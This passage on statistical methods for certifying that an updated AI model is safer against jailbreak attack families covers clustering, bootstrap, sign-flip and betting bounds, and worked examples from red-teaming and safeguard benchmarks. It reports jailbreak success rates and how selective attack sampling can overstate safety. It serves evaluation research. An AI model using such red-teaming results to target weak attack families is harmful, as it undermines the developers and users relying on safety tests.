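When all families have the same number of prompts, the standard error is simply the standard deviation of the family gains divided by √G. In the running example, the estimated gain is 2.0 points, and the other figures depend on how much the families differ:

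| | Prompts independent | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the 20 family gains | 2.2 points | 3.1 points | 5.4 points |
| Standard error | 0.50 points | 0.70 points | 1.21 points |
| Lower bound | 1.1 points | 0.8 points | −0.1 points |
| Safer by more than 1 point? | Yes | No | No |
| Safer at all? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Not worse by more than 1 point? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

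The developer loses the 1-point certificate at both correlations, just as when ρ is known. At ρ = 0.05, the larger multiplier also lowers the bound from almost exactly zero to slightly below zero.

If the family gains follow a normal distribution, the t bound has an error rate of exactly 5%, even with very few families. Averaging over 100 prompts smooths out chance variation between prompts, but it does not make the differences between attack families normally distributed. An update may fix two families completely and leave the others unchanged, and 20 values are too few to describe such a distribution well.

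Miller's paired version of the cluster-robust formula omits the factor G / (G − 1) and uses a normal multiplier. These choices make little difference for the benchmarks in that paper, which have 250 to 1,045 clusters. With fewer clusters, the error is larger. If family gains are normally distributed, a one-sided 5% lower bound built this way would exceed the true gain in 6.3% of repetitions with 20 families, 7.7% with 10 and 12.5% with four.

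Economists have studied these errors most closely, because their data often come in clusters such as states. Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan ran an experiment on over 500,000 earnings records with an average intraclass correlation of about 0.03. Tests that ignored the clusters found effects in more than 67% of trials, even though the laws being tested were made up.

Cluster-robust standard errors are the usual way to account for clustering, and they work when there are enough clusters. In a simulation repeated 500 times, *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that 95% intervals built from these errors reached their nominal coverage, while intervals that ignored the clusters fell short. With very few clusters, a cluster-robust test can reject a true hypothesis more often than a test that ignores the clusters. *On the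 Use of Design-Based Simulations* (2026) describes a setting with four groups in which a cluster-robust test at the 5% level did so about 29.6% of the time, compared with about 17.6% for the test that ignored the groups.

No minimum number of clusters is safe in every case. MacKinnon (2025), in *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?*, points out that most of the theory covers only very large numbers of clusters, and that other features of the data, such as the size of the clusters, can matter greatly.

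### Families of different sizes

Suppose the 2,000 prompts consist of one family with 1,050 prompts and 19 families with 50 each. The large family gets 52.5% of the weight in the average. If the true gains vary equally from family to family and this variation accounts for most of the uncertainty, the average is about as uncertain as one from 3.5 families of equal size.

The cluster-robust formula does not reflect this. The large family contributes more than half of the average, which pulls the average close to that family's gain and makes the family's deviation look small. In this example, the formula's standard error is a little over half the correct size. By a rough calculation that assumes normally distributed gains, the "5%" bound would exceed the true gain about one time in five.

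A better standard error for such data comes from the cluster jackknife. The analyst leaves out each family in turn, recalculates the average gain D̂₍₋g₎ from the rest, and computes

SE² = (G − 1) / G × Σ_g (D̂₍₋g₎ − D̂)².

Leaving out the large family changes the average a lot, which shows how much influence that family has. On average, the jackknife gives almost exactly the right variance in this example. With families of equal size, it gives the same result as the ordinary formula. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) tested jackknife-based methods on 205,566 simulated observations in 50 clusters. The methods performed well even though cluster sizes were proportional to company incorporations in US states, which made Delaware far larger than the rest.

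The jackknife is also useful for binary labels. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2024), in *Cluster-Robust Jackknife and Bootstrap Inference for Binary Response Models*, warn that the most common cluster-robust variance estimator can be very unreliable in models of binary outcomes. The jackknife is the simplest alternative they study. An analyst who fits a logistic regression to safe and unsafe labels should therefore not rely on the software's default variance estimate.

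Another solution is to take an unweighted average of the 20 family gains and apply the t bound to them as 20 observations. The large family then no longer dominates the result, but the quantity under test changes. If the large family has a gain of 4 points and the others have none, the average over prompts is 2.1 points and the average over families is 0.2. The right choice of average depends on the target, so the developer must set the weights in the plan before anyone sees the outcomes. A developer who builds the confirmation set from scratch can avoid the choice by writing the same number of prompts for every family.

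Reporting the result with each family left out in turn is also a simple way to show readers whether it depends on one attack. If one family in the example has 23 more gains than losses and the other 19 together have 17 more, the average gain without that family is only 0.9 points.

### Resampling whole families

The cluster bootstrap estimates the error by simulation. The analyst draws 20 families with replacement from the 20 in the test, keeping all prompts in a family and both versions' results together. Some families appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst calculates the average gain for this draw, repeats the process, say 10,000 times, and takes the 500th smallest average as the lower bound.

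This percentile bootstrap is attractive for complicated estimators because it needs no formula for the standard error. But it has the same two faults as the uncorrected calculation above. The resampled averages vary too little, by a factor of √(19/20), and the percentile ignores the uncertainty of that variation. If the averages are roughly normal, the bootstrap bound is about 0.9 points at ρ = 0.01 and just above zero at ρ = 0.05. At ρ = 0.05, the developer would report that the new version is safer, which the t bound does not support.

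*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) measured how the method deteriorates on language-model benchmarks when the clusters are fewer and larger. Each draw took 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics test that generates its questions from templates. With two problems from each of 50 templates, intervals from a bootstrap over templates contained the true value in 97% of draws. This fell to 93% with five problems from each of 20 templates, and to 85% with ten from each of 10. In that last case, intervals that treated the problems as independent contained the true value in only 54% of draws.

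Resampling cannot fix a test that has only a few sources. In the same paper, a bootstrap over software repositories in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, had 91% coverage with eight repositories of five tasks each and zero coverage with a single repository of 40 tasks. With only one repository, every resample is identical, so the interval has no width, however different other repositories might be.

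*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) packages these methods as a Python library that takes a table with one row per evaluation item. One of its functions resamples whole clusters, but the function that compares two models flips or resamples individual items. A developer who gives that function all 2,000 prompts would get a result that ignores the families. If the developer instead subtracts the margin from the 20 family averages and uses those as input, the test would be at the right level.

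The library's bootstrap intervals passed a coverage check with 200 simulated trials. With that many trials, the measured coverage of a correct 95% interval has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the check would detect a large error but not a true coverage of 93%. A developer who relies on a bound for a release can run a more relevant check by generating thousands of artificial tests with a spread similar to that of the discovery families and a true gain exactly at the margin, then counting how many tests produce a certificate.

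### Flipping the signs of whole families

The sign-flip test replaces the normal distribution with an assumption of symmetry. Suppose the true gain is exactly m, and a family's gain is as likely to lie a given distance above m as below it. Whether each difference d_g − m is positive or negative is then like a coin toss. The analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Subtract the margin from each family's gain and average the results.
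2. Recalculate that average for every possible combination of plus and minus signs.
3. Take as the p-value the share of combinations whose average is at least as large as the observed one.

Twenty families give 1,048,576 combinations, which a computer can list quickly. To find a lower bound, the analyst repeats the test with different margins and takes the smallest one that the test does not reject at the 5% level. In the example, the p-value for a margin of 1 point is about 8% at ρ = 0.01 and 20% at ρ = 0.05. The lower bounds are close to those of the t method, 0.8 and −0.1.

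Economists usually run this test with the wild cluster bootstrap, which Cameron, Gelbach and Miller proposed in 2008. The analyst calculates every prompt's deviation from m, multiplies all deviations in a family by the same random sign, and adds m back. This produces an artificial dataset in which the true gain equals the margin. The analyst repeats this several thousand times and recalculates the t statistic, (D̂ − m) / SE, for each dataset. The p-value is the share of these t statistics that are at least as large as the one from the real data.

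Imposing the margin as the null hypothesis means measuring the deviations from m instead of from the observed average. This matters most when there are few clusters. If the clusters are equal in size, the wild bootstrap and the sign-flip test give the same p-value, apart from random simulation error. This is because flipping signs leaves the sum of the squared differences unchanged, so the t statistic always rises and falls with the average. The two p-values can differ if the clusters are unequal in size.

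The best-known failure of the wild bootstrap occurs when a new policy applies to only a few clusters, such as two states out of 50. Tests that impose the null hypothesis then almost never detect an effect, and tests that do not impose it detect far too many. A paired safety evaluation avoids this problem because it runs both versions on every family. The problem would return if the developer ran the old version on some families and the new one on others. Very uneven cluster sizes are still a risk, because econometricians have proved that the wild bootstrap can fail even in huge samples if the sizes follow a power law with an exponent below two.

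The number of families limits how small the p-value can be. Four families allow only 16 combinations of signs, so the smallest one-sided p-value is 1/16, or 6.25%, even if the new version is far safer in all four. With five families the minimum is 1/32, or 3.1%, and the new version has to beat the margin in every family to reach it. A certificate is still possible with four families using the t bound, with a multiplier of 2.353, but this relies on an assumption of normality that can't be tested with four values.

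An even simpler sign test counts only the families in which the new version's gain exceeds the margin, and requires at least 15 out of 20. But it tests the median family's gain, so the new version could pass while losing so much in the other five families that its average gain is negative.

### AgentFaultBench

A recent study of AI agents shows how much the choice of cluster can matter. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) tested whether advice helps an agent finish its task after a software tool fails. The agents had to read files, create an issue and write a report in an isolated installation of GitLab, a platform for software projects. When an agent tried to stop too early, it received either specific guidance or a neutral message to continue.

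Guidance lowered the success rate by 8.3 points for GPT-4o mini, the oldest of the three models in the main comparison. The study's 216 matched pairs came from nine tasks, each run twice in every combination of two agent frameworks and six conditions. In 20 pairs the agent succeeded only with the neutral message, and in two pairs only with guidance.

| Independent unit | Number of units | Two-sided p-value |
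|---|---|---|
| Matched pair of runs (exact McNemar test) | 216 | 0.0001 |
| Task (sign flips) | 9 | 0.016 |
| Incident family (sign flips) | 3 | 0.25 |

Gupta reports the results for tasks and families; the result for pairs follows from the counts. The nine tasks belong to three families of incidents, such as overwriting evidence. With three families, there are eight combinations of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.25, and no effect on these tasks, however large, would have been significant when tested by family.

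This does not show that the harm was an accident. All 20 losses occurred when the tool had imposed a rate limit, and in each the agent made no further tool calls after receiving the guidance. The pattern convincingly explains what happened on these tasks, but it is much weaker evidence about new kinds of incident. Gupta treats the tests as exploratory because they came after the data.

The study also shows why a bootstrap over a few tasks can mislead. In a later experiment with Claude Opus 5.5, all 96 pairs tied, so the bootstrap interval had zero width, just as the ordinary standard error is zero when there are no discordant pairs. Gupta warns that such intervals establish neither significance nor equivalence.

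### When one family dominates the result

Unsafe responses are rare, and they may be concentrated in one family. Suppose one family has a gain of 40 points and the other 19 have none. The average gain is again 2.0 points, but the standard error is also 2.0 points. The average and its standard error are always equal when only one family has a non-zero gain, so the t statistic is 1 however large that gain is. The t bound is about −1.5 points, and the sign-flip test gives a p-value of 50%.

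The percentile bootstrap gives a lower bound of zero, because 36% of the resamples leave out the improved family. That is less cautious than the t bound, but none of these methods would confirm that the new version is safer. This seems right for a claim about attacks in general, because the developer has fixed one attack and has no evidence of an effect on others.

The errors become dangerous when the unusual family is missing from the test. If the new version is 3 points safer against 95% of attack families but 40 points less safe against the other 5%, the true average gain is 0.85 points, which is below the margin of 1 point. A random sample of 20 families has a 36% chance of containing none of the bad ones. The developer then sees gains of around 3 points in every sampled family and, if the standard error is 0.5 points, calculates a lower bound of about 2.1 points.

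The rate of false certification in this case is therefore about 35% instead of 5%. The t bound, the bootstrap and the sign-flip test all fail because no calculation on 20 similar values can reveal a different kind of value that is missing from the sample. Even if none of the 20 families shows a problem, up to 13.9% of all families could have one, by the exact bound that Zhu and Chang applied to their 20 physical components.

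### Bounds that allow for unseen families

Hoeffding's inequality covers this possibility by allowing for the worst distribution within the known range. A family's gain lies between −1 and +1, so the calculation is the same as for single prompts, with 20 families in place of 2,000 prompts. The allowance is √(2 ln(20) / 20), or about 55 points. The lower bound is −53 points, which is useless here. Reducing the allowance to 1 point would take about 60,000 families.

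Betting bounds use the same range but are often much tighter. The simplest one is

L = [(1 + d₁)(1 + d₂) … (1 + d_G) / 20]^(1/G) − 1.

If the true average gain is D, each factor (1 + d_g) / (1 + D) is non-negative and has an expected value of 1. If the families are independent, the product of all the factors is also non-negative with an expected value of 1, so by Markov's inequality it reaches 20 or more in at most 5% of repetitions. L exceeds D only when the product exceeds 20, so L also exceeds D in at most 5% of repetitions.

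The name comes from interpreting the product as the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and stakes everything on each family in turn. In a fair game, the gambler will rarely multiply the initial stake by 20. In more refined versions, the gambler stakes only part of the wealth and adjusts the fraction after each family, but must set it before seeing the next result.

In the example, this bound is about −12 points for either value of ρ, which is far better than Hoeffding's but still too low for a margin of 1 point. If families vary as much as ρ = 0.01 implies, supporting the 1-point claim would take roughly 320 of them. When the improvement is only a point or two, an auditor who tests a few dozen families must therefore accept some assumption about the shape of the distribution. The auditor can make that assumption more plausible by searching for attacks that the update might have made worse.

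### Attacks crossed with requests

When a test applies every attack to the same requests, the attack families are no longer independent. Suppose the 20 families in the example use the same 100 requests. The two-way cluster-robust variance allows for correlation through shared attacks and through shared requests:

V = V(attack) + V(request) − V(prompt).

For the first term, the analyst adds up the deviations d − D̂ within each attack, squares each total, adds the squares and divides by n². The second term is calculated the same way, but with the deviations grouped by request. Both terms include every prompt's squared deviation, so the third term subtracts one copy.

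Suppose ρ is 0.01 for prompts that share an attack and 0.05 for prompts that share a request. Grouping by attack alone gives a standard error of about 0.70 points and an L of 0.8. The two-way formula raises the standard error to 0.85 points. With the t quantile for 19 degrees of freedom, L falls to 0.5.

The degrees of freedom should come from the grouping with fewer clusters. The MLCommons benchmark of Maple and colleagues has 11 attacks in its analysis, so a comparison of two versions would have 10 degrees of freedom despite its 264 requests. With few clusters, the subtraction can also make V too small or even negative. The usual fallback is the larger of the two one-way variances. Leaving out the subtraction is more cautious and would lower L to about 0.3 in the example.

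AgentFaultBench has this crossed structure too, since it tests every task with every fault type. Grouping by task treats the nine tasks as separate evidence that guidance does harm. But all 20 losses came from two fault types, both rate limits, so a claim about tool failures in general would need more fault types as well as more tasks.

### A safeguard study with 47 bundles

*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) combines a locked plan, whole-cluster resampling and a distribution-free check. The study measured whether safeguards on biology assistants intervene more often on dual-use questions, which could also serve harmful purposes, than on matched benign ones. It used the 141 prompts of RefusalBench (Weidener et al.), which form 47 bundles of three. Each bundle provided one observation, the difference in intervention between its dual-use and benign prompts.

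Before collecting the new responses, Mahato fixed the tasks, models, prompts, thresholds, treatment of invalid outputs and decision rule in a manifest, which an external authority timestamped on 6 August 2026. The study tested two models with three safeguards each, giving six configurations. A configuration passed if it intervened on few enough ordinary laboratory questions and the lower bound for its selectivity (the average difference across bundles) was above zero. The study succeeded if at least two configurations passed.

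With six configurations, each lower bound had an error rate of 0.05 / 6, or 0.83%. Mahato resampled the 47 bundles 10,000 times and took the matching quantile, which is roughly the 83rd smallest average. After seeing the results, Mahato added a Hoeffding bound at the same error rate, which subtracts 45.1 points from the observed average. The betting bounds in the table follow from the published counts, using 120 instead of 20 in the formula because 0.05 / 6 is 1/120.

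| Configuration | Selectivity (points) | Bootstrap bound | Hoeffding bound | Betting bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 with Gemini moderator | 51.1 | 34.0 | 5.9 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with word-based rules | 55.3 | 38.3 | 10.2 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini moderator | 6.4 | −12.8 | −38.8 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with word-based rules | 2.1 | −17.0 | −43.0 | – |

The two remaining configurations failed because they intervened too often on ordinary questions. Both Opus configurations passed, so the study met its criterion. A percentile bootstrap with 47 clusters is only approximate, especially so far out in the tail, but Hoeffding's bound, which needs no approximation, gives the same conclusion because the effect exceeds 50 points. With a gain of 2 points, the Hoeffding lower bound from 47 clusters would be −43.

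The bounds are enough to answer the registered question, but the two passes do not show that two safeguards worked. Opus alone refused all 47 dual-use prompts and 21 of the 47 benign ones, a selectivity of 55.3 points. The word-based rules did not change selectivity, and the Gemini moderator reduced it by 4.3 points. Dividing the error rate by six protects against false positives among related tests, but the two passes still reflect one effect and are not independent confirmations.

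All these calculations, including Hoeffding's, assume that the bundles are independent. They may not be, because the changes between Opus versions on the same benchmark clustered by type of biological task. Mahato had used the same 47 bundles with other models while developing the method, so the study tested new models and responses but not new topics. Mahato therefore claims a result only for this fixed benchmark.

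A follow-up on different prompts used 104 matched pairs from BioCalibrate, a dataset whose creator had used a language model to expand 30 handwritten questions into many variants. The lower bounds for selectivity were 35.6 and 51.0 points, but Mahato could not group the pairs by original question because the published records do not link them. If the pairs came evenly from all 30 questions and variants of the same question always gave identical results, the bounds would fall to roughly 25 and 42 points, still well above zero. With a similar increase in error, the lower bound for a 2-point gain would fall below zero, so a developer should record the source of every prompt in the manifest before locking the set.

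Even so, neither policy passed the follow-up. The upper bounds on the share of benign questions affected were 51.8% and 40.9%, above the plan's 20% limit.

The table below compares the methods. The bounds are for the running example at ρ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.05, and the numbers of families are rough guides.

| Method | Lower bound (points) | Assumption besides independent families | Usable number of families | Known failure |
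|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster-robust standard error with t quantile | 0.8 / −0.1 | Roughly normal family gains, similar sizes | About 20 or more | Error rate far above 5% if one family dominates |
| t bound on family means | 0.8 / −0.1 | Roughly normal family gains | About 20; fewer if normality is credible | Tests a different average when sizes differ |
| Percentile bootstrap of whole families | 0.9 / 0.05 | Tested families reflect the full range | About 50 or more | Bound too high with few families; no width if all agree |
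| Wild cluster bootstrap with margin imposed | 0.8 / −0.1 | Gains symmetric around their average | At least 5, preferably 10 or more | Very unequal sizes |
| Sign flips on family gains minus m | 0.8 / −0.1 | Gains symmetric around their average | At least 5, preferably 10 or more | Rare families with large losses |
| Hoeffding bound on family means | −53 / −53 | Known range | Any, but about 60,000 for an allowance of 1 point | Too loose for small gains |
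| Betting bound on family means | −12 / −12 | Known range, stakes set in advance | Any, but hundreds for a 1-point claim | Too loose for small gains with few families |
| Two-way variance with t quantile | 0.5 (ρ = 0.01 for attacks, 0.05 for requests) | Attacks and requests each independent | About 20 of each | Variance too small or negative with few groups |

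## Attack families as a fixed list or as a sample

At ρ = 0.05, the t bound in the running example is −0.1 points because it includes error from the choice of these 20 attack families. Including that error is correct for a certificate about attacks in general. If the certificate covers only the 20 families in the test, their choice adds no error, and a bound computed from individual prompts can be valid.

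### Two certificates from the same data

Under the fixed-list target, D is the average true gain over the 20 tested families. Repeating the evaluation would mean writing new prompts for the same families. If the update works unusually well against one family, that large gain would recur in every repetition, so it is part of D and not an error in estimating it. Survey statisticians call groups treated this way strata.

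The analyst estimates the gain in each family, D̂_g, and combines the estimates with weights w_g that add up to 1:

D̂ = Σ_g w_g D̂_g and SE² = Σ_g w_g² s_g² / n_g,

where n_g is the number of prompts in family g and s_g² is the variance of the paired scores inside it. Differences between families do not enter the standard error. With ρ = 0.05, 95% of the total variance of 0.0496 lies inside families, which is 0.0471 per prompt. With equal weights and 100 prompts per family, the standard error is √(0.0471 / 2,000), or 0.49 points, and L is about 1.2 points. The simple bound of 1.18 points, which ignores families altogether, is also valid for this target and even slightly cautious. Its 25% rate of false certification at this ρ applies only to claims about a wider population.

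| | Fixed-list certificate | Population certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "On new prompts from the 20 attack families named in the annex, each family counting equally, the new version's unsafe rate is more than 1 point lower. This says nothing about other families." | "Averaged over all attack families in the population from which we drew these 20 at random, including families we did not test, the new version's unsafe rate is more than 1 point lower." |
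| What changes in a repetition | The prompts | The families and the prompts |
| Lower bound at ρ = 0.05 | 1.2 points | −0.1 points |
| Verdict | Issued | Refused |

A developer who writes "more than 1 point safer against jailbreaks" has made neither statement clearly, and most readers will assume the broader one.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes a similar distinction for benchmark scores. As Executive Gov summarises it, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalised accuracy is performance across a broader population of similar questions. NIST estimates the two separately. In the example, the fixed set would be the 2,000 prompts themselves. If each version always gave the same answer to a given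 prompt, the gain on that set would be exactly 2.0 points and would need no bound. The fixed-list certificate extends to new prompts from the same families, and the population certificate extends to new families as well.

### When to adjust for clustering

Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) show in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that checking whether outcomes within a family are correlated cannot determine which of the two bounds to use, although many analysts choose that way. In their framework, an analyst has reason to cluster if the sample leaves out some clusters of the population or if whole clusters tend to receive the same treatment. Only the first reason can apply in a paired safety test, because both versions answer every prompt.

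The 2017 version of the paper simulates an extreme case. The population had 10 million units in 100 clusters, and a treatment raised the outcome by 1 in half of the clusters and lowered it by 1 in the other half, so the average effect was zero. Each sample took 1% of the units at random and included every cluster. Over 10,000 samples, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true average effect 95.0% of the time. The clustered standard error was about seven times as large, and its intervals contained the true value every time. If the 100 clusters had instead been a random draw from 1,000, the clustered standard error would have been correct. The sample doesn't show which situation holds, so the analyst has to know how the clusters were chosen.

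The argument for the stratified bound in the running example has three premises:

1. The certificate is about the 20 named families.
2. All 20 are in the test.
3. Within each family, the prompts are independent draws from a described source, such as a template filled with randomly chosen requests.

If these premises hold, a repetition differs only in its prompts, and the error should reflect only the variation among prompts. The developer can make the first two premises true by careful wording, but the third needs checking. If all 20 families use the same 100 requests, and the shared requests account for another 5% of the variance, the standard error rises from 0.49 to 0.69 points. L then falls to about 0.9 points, and the developer loses even the fixed-list certificate. The developer can fix this by grouping the outcomes by request or writing separate requests for each family.

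The argument for the population bound also has three premises:

1. The certificate is about attacks in general, most of which are not in the test.
2. The tested families are independent random draws from those attacks.
3. The gains in 20 families are regular enough for the t bound to work.

If these hold, another draw of families would have given a different average, and the error has to include that variation.

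A target between these two is possible when the population is a finite list. Abadie and colleagues show that if a test includes a share q of all clusters, the correct variance is q times the variance if every cluster were observed, plus (1 − q) times the clustered variance. Suppose an outside catalogue lists 40 attack families and an auditor draws 20 at random to test a claim fixed beforehand. With q = ½ and ρ = 0.05, the standard error is about 0.93 points and L is about 0.4. The auditor could certify that the new version is safer across the catalogue, but not that it is safer by more than 1 point.

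Clustering without a reason can inflate standard errors. In a US Census sample of 2.6 million people from every state, Abadie and colleagues estimated how college attendance relates to earnings. The standard error was 0.0269 with clustering by state and 0.0012 without clustering. Their own estimator, which accounts for the sample including every state, gave 0.0035.

### Are tested families a random sample?

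The weakest part of the population argument is the premise that attacks are sampled at random, because test builders rarely have a list of all attacks to draw from. The selection in the MLCommons benchmark is unusually well documented. Maple and colleagues took attacks from published research, practitioner reports and community submissions, and invented none of their own. They tried several settings of each attack on about 15 development prompts and three models, and kept the settings with the highest success rates. They also kept only requests that had drawn unsafe responses from at least two of 12 systems. Among these, they favoured requests that most systems had handled safely and that were easy to adapt. This selection makes the test demanding, but it produces a collection of well-known attacks at their most effective.

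A test set built from published attack families probably makes the new version look safer than it is, because developers read the same publications as test builders and can train against the attacks in them. Suppose an update improves safety by 3 points against published families and by 0.5 points against everything else. As the developer added more published families to the test, a confidence bound that accounts for clustering by family would approach 3 points. Clustering accounts for random variation in which families are chosen, but it doesn't correct for bias in the selection.

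Attacks invented after release are a harder problem because no sample drawn today can include them. Attackers also search for weaknesses in the version in service, so the families they find will tend to be ones where that version does badly, and may not resemble a random draw from any population that existed before release.

The number of clusters depends on how finely attacks are grouped. The taxonomy that Maple and colleagues use divides single-turn attacks into 4 families, 8 categories and 17 mechanisms, so a test with one attack per mechanism could have 4, 8 or 17 clusters. The multiplier in the t bound would be 2.35, 1.89 or 1.75, respectively. The standard error could also change, because results for related mechanisms may be correlated.

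A single attack family may also vary more than one test can show. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran 36 configurations of one attack on the same model and the same 100 requests. The success rate averaged 16% but ranged from 0% to 81%, and the attack succeeded on every request under at least one configuration. A developer who tests only one configuration therefore learns little about the family. For a fixed-list certificate, the developer should either draw configurations at random or name the tested one in the claim.

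The clustered bound is still worth reporting even when nobody drew the attack families at random. Results differ measurably between the tested families, and the clustered standard error shows how far the average would move if the test had used another set with the same spread. In the example, the gap between 1.2 and −0.1 points shows that the apparent gain depends heavily on the choice of families. But the developer should then label the −0.1 figure a sensitivity check, because it doesn't have a 5% error rate for attacks in general. A population certificate is justified only if the developer can describe a real population and how the families were drawn from it.

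### How much each family counts

The choice of weights can reverse the sign of D. In the running example, one family could account for 1 of the 70 gains and 18 of the 30 losses, a net loss of 17 points. The other 19 families would then have 69 gains and 12 losses between them, and each could have a net gain of 3 points. The table uses these figures as the true gains.

| Weighting | Weight of the losing family | Average gain |
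|---|---|---|
| By family | 5% | 2.0 points |
| By prompt, if the losing family supplied only 10 of 2,000 prompts | 0.5% | 2.9 points |
| By expected use, if the losing family makes up 30% of real attacks | 30% | −3.0 points |

The new version's average gain turns negative once the family on which it does worse accounts for more than 15% of attacks. With equal weights, the stratified lower bound on the gain is about 1.2 points, so the developer can certify a gain of more than 1 point on the listed families. If that family gets 30% of the weight, the same outcomes show the old version to be safer, with a lower bound of about 0.9 points on the difference. Each bound is valid for its own weighting of the families.

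Weighting by prompt is hard to defend, since the number of prompts usually reflects how easy they were to write. Weighting by family is simple, but a taxonomy that splits one technique into two entries doubles its influence. The choice of weights matters because attacks differ so much in strength. In the MLCommons benchmark, the average rate of unsafe responses across the tested systems was 35.7% and 32.8% for two attack categories, but between 12.0% and 14.9% for four others. An update can reduce the rate by far more in the stronger categories, so giving them more weight will often change the average gain.

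Weighting attack families by expected use comes closest to measuring harm, and it is the right choice when a provider has good records of real attacks. But the weights can change in response to the update. If the new version is weak against one family, attackers will use that family more, and its share of attacks may rise from last year's 5% to 30%. The developer should therefore report the average under the alternative weights as well as under those in the locked plan.

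### An average gain that hides a loss

No choice of weights protects users from a large loss in one family if gains elsewhere can offset it. Zhang and colleagues construct an example with eight slices in which the full update improves seven by 0.14 each and worsens the eighth by 0.06, six times the tolerated loss of 0.01. The average still improves by 0.115.

Published results for different models show a similar pattern. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open models with the same 50 harmful requests. When a language model scored the content of each answer, the average success rate was 47% for Vicuna-7B and 23% for Qwen3-8B. One attack succeeded more often on Qwen3-8B, at 50% compared with 32% on Vicuna-7B. However, these are not successive versions of one model, and an 18-point difference on 50 requests is weak evidence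 when it is the only increase among eight comparisons. With a cruder scoring method based on refusal phrases, the same attack was slightly less successful on Qwen3-8B, at 72% compared with 78%.

The two targets can give very different lower bounds in real data, as they do for the average gain of 24 points. The bound is about 19 points if the eight attacks are a fixed list, according to a rough calculation that treats all the outcomes as independent even though the attacks share their requests. The t bound for a population of attacks is about 5 points, because the gains from individual attacks range from −18 to 64 points.

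To rule out a hidden loss, the developer can require every family to pass its own non-inferiority test. Statisticians call this an intersection–union test. The new version passes only if the largest family p-value is at most 5%, with no correction for the number of families. This 5% error rate applies only to the joint decision. If the developer also reports the 20 separate bounds, about one will be too high on average, so a reader who needs all 20 to be right at once needs a stricter calculation.

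In the example with one losing family, suppose the developer tolerates a loss of 5 points in any family. Each of the 19 improved families might have 4 gains and 1 loss, or 3 gains and no losses. Exact Clopper–Pearson limits combined with a Bonferroni correction give lower bounds of −4.3 points in the first case and −3.0 in the second, so all 19 pass. The losing family's bound is about −27 points, so the new version fails. Most of the families would fail at a tolerance of 1 point, because with 100 prompts this method requires at least seven gains even when there are no losses.

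The developer can also combine the two requirements, asking for an average gain above 1 point and no family worse by more than 5 points. Both have to pass, so each can be tested at the full 5% level. This seems the most sensible form for a fixed-list certificate, because the average is more precise than the single-family estimates, and the limit on each family catches a large loss. It still offers no protection against families missing from the list.

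### Splitting the data for each target

The target also determines how the developer should divide the prompts between discovery and confirmation. The example has 4,000 prompts, 100 from each of 40 families.

For a fixed-list certificate, the developer splits the prompts within each family, using 50 for discovery and 50 for confirmation. The locked set again has 2,000 prompts but now covers all 40 families. With the same counts and ρ = 0.05, the stratified bound is still about 1.2 points. Near-copies and prompts built from the same request have to stay on the same side of the split.

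For a population certificate, the developer assigns each whole attack family either to choosing the claim or to confirming it, as in the design described earlier. The 20 confirmation families are then new to whoever chose the claim.

A common mistake is to choose a claim on the discovery prompts, confirm it on sibling prompts from the same families, and then describe it as a result about attacks in general. Suppose a developer compares 20 checkpoints, none of which is safer than the old version across the whole population of attacks. Each checkpoint does better than the old version in some families and worse in others. These differences have a standard deviation of 5 points across families and are unrelated from one checkpoint to the next. They do not cancel completely when averaged over the 40 families on the list, so each checkpoint's true average gain on the list varies around zero with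 a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

The developer picks the checkpoint with the best discovery result, which shows an average gain of about 1.7 points. Part of that gain is due to chance in the choice of prompts, and testing on sibling prompts removes it. The rest is due to chance in which families were sampled. It remains because the sibling prompts come from the same families, so the confirmation result still averages about 1.25 points. This result is correct for the fixed list, because the chosen checkpoint is safer against those 40 families. For the population of families, the true gain is zero, but even a clustered t bound on the sibling prompts would exceed zero about a third of the time. The clustered formula accounts for chance in the sampling of families, but not for selecting the checkpoint that did best on them. When whole families are held out for confirmation, the rate returns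 to about 5%.

A developer who wants both certificates can lock 20 families entirely and half the prompts in the other 20. This leaves only 1,000 prompts for discovery. The population bound uses the 20 untouched families. The fixed-list bound uses all 3,000 locked prompts and weights the 40 families equally.

### What happens when the groups are new

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, measured how often a guarantee fails when the groups encountered in use differ from those used to establish it. They studied selective classifiers, which accept inputs classified with high confidence and pass the rest to a person. A statistical bound sets the confidence threshold to keep the error rate among accepted inputs below a chosen limit, and this guarantee is allowed to fail up to 10% of the time.

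The main comparison used six simulated groups that differed in how common and how detectable the errors were. Random splits included all six groups in both the data used to set the threshold and the data used to test it. Grouped splits set the threshold on three groups and tested it on the other three. Over 100 repetitions, thresholds based on Clopper–Pearson and betting bounds exceeded the error limit in at most 1% of trials with random splits and in 9% to 30% with grouped splits. With a 10% limit, the Clopper–Pearson threshold exceeded it in none of the random splits and 27% of the grouped ones (95% interval, 19% to 37%). Both kinds of split used the same bounds and simulated groups, so the difference came from testing on unseen groups.

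The simulation used large differences between groups, and results on real data varied. For detectors of AI-generated images, failures of the Clopper–Pearson threshold rose from zero to between 2% and 6% when the images came from unseen generators. For detectors of faulty machine sounds, with a limit of 40%, failures rose from at most 2% to between 18% and 26% in three of four versions. One difficult machine type caused essentially all the failures in the version that Zhou and Wang examined. Grouped runs broke the limit 63% of the time when the test set included that machine type, and never otherwise.

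These bounds assume that individual examples are drawn independently from the population in use, and the stratified bound makes the same assumption within its listed families. The study therefore shows the danger of treating a guarantee for a fixed list of families as a guarantee for the population. It did not test clustered bounds, which would have had only three groups in the main simulation.

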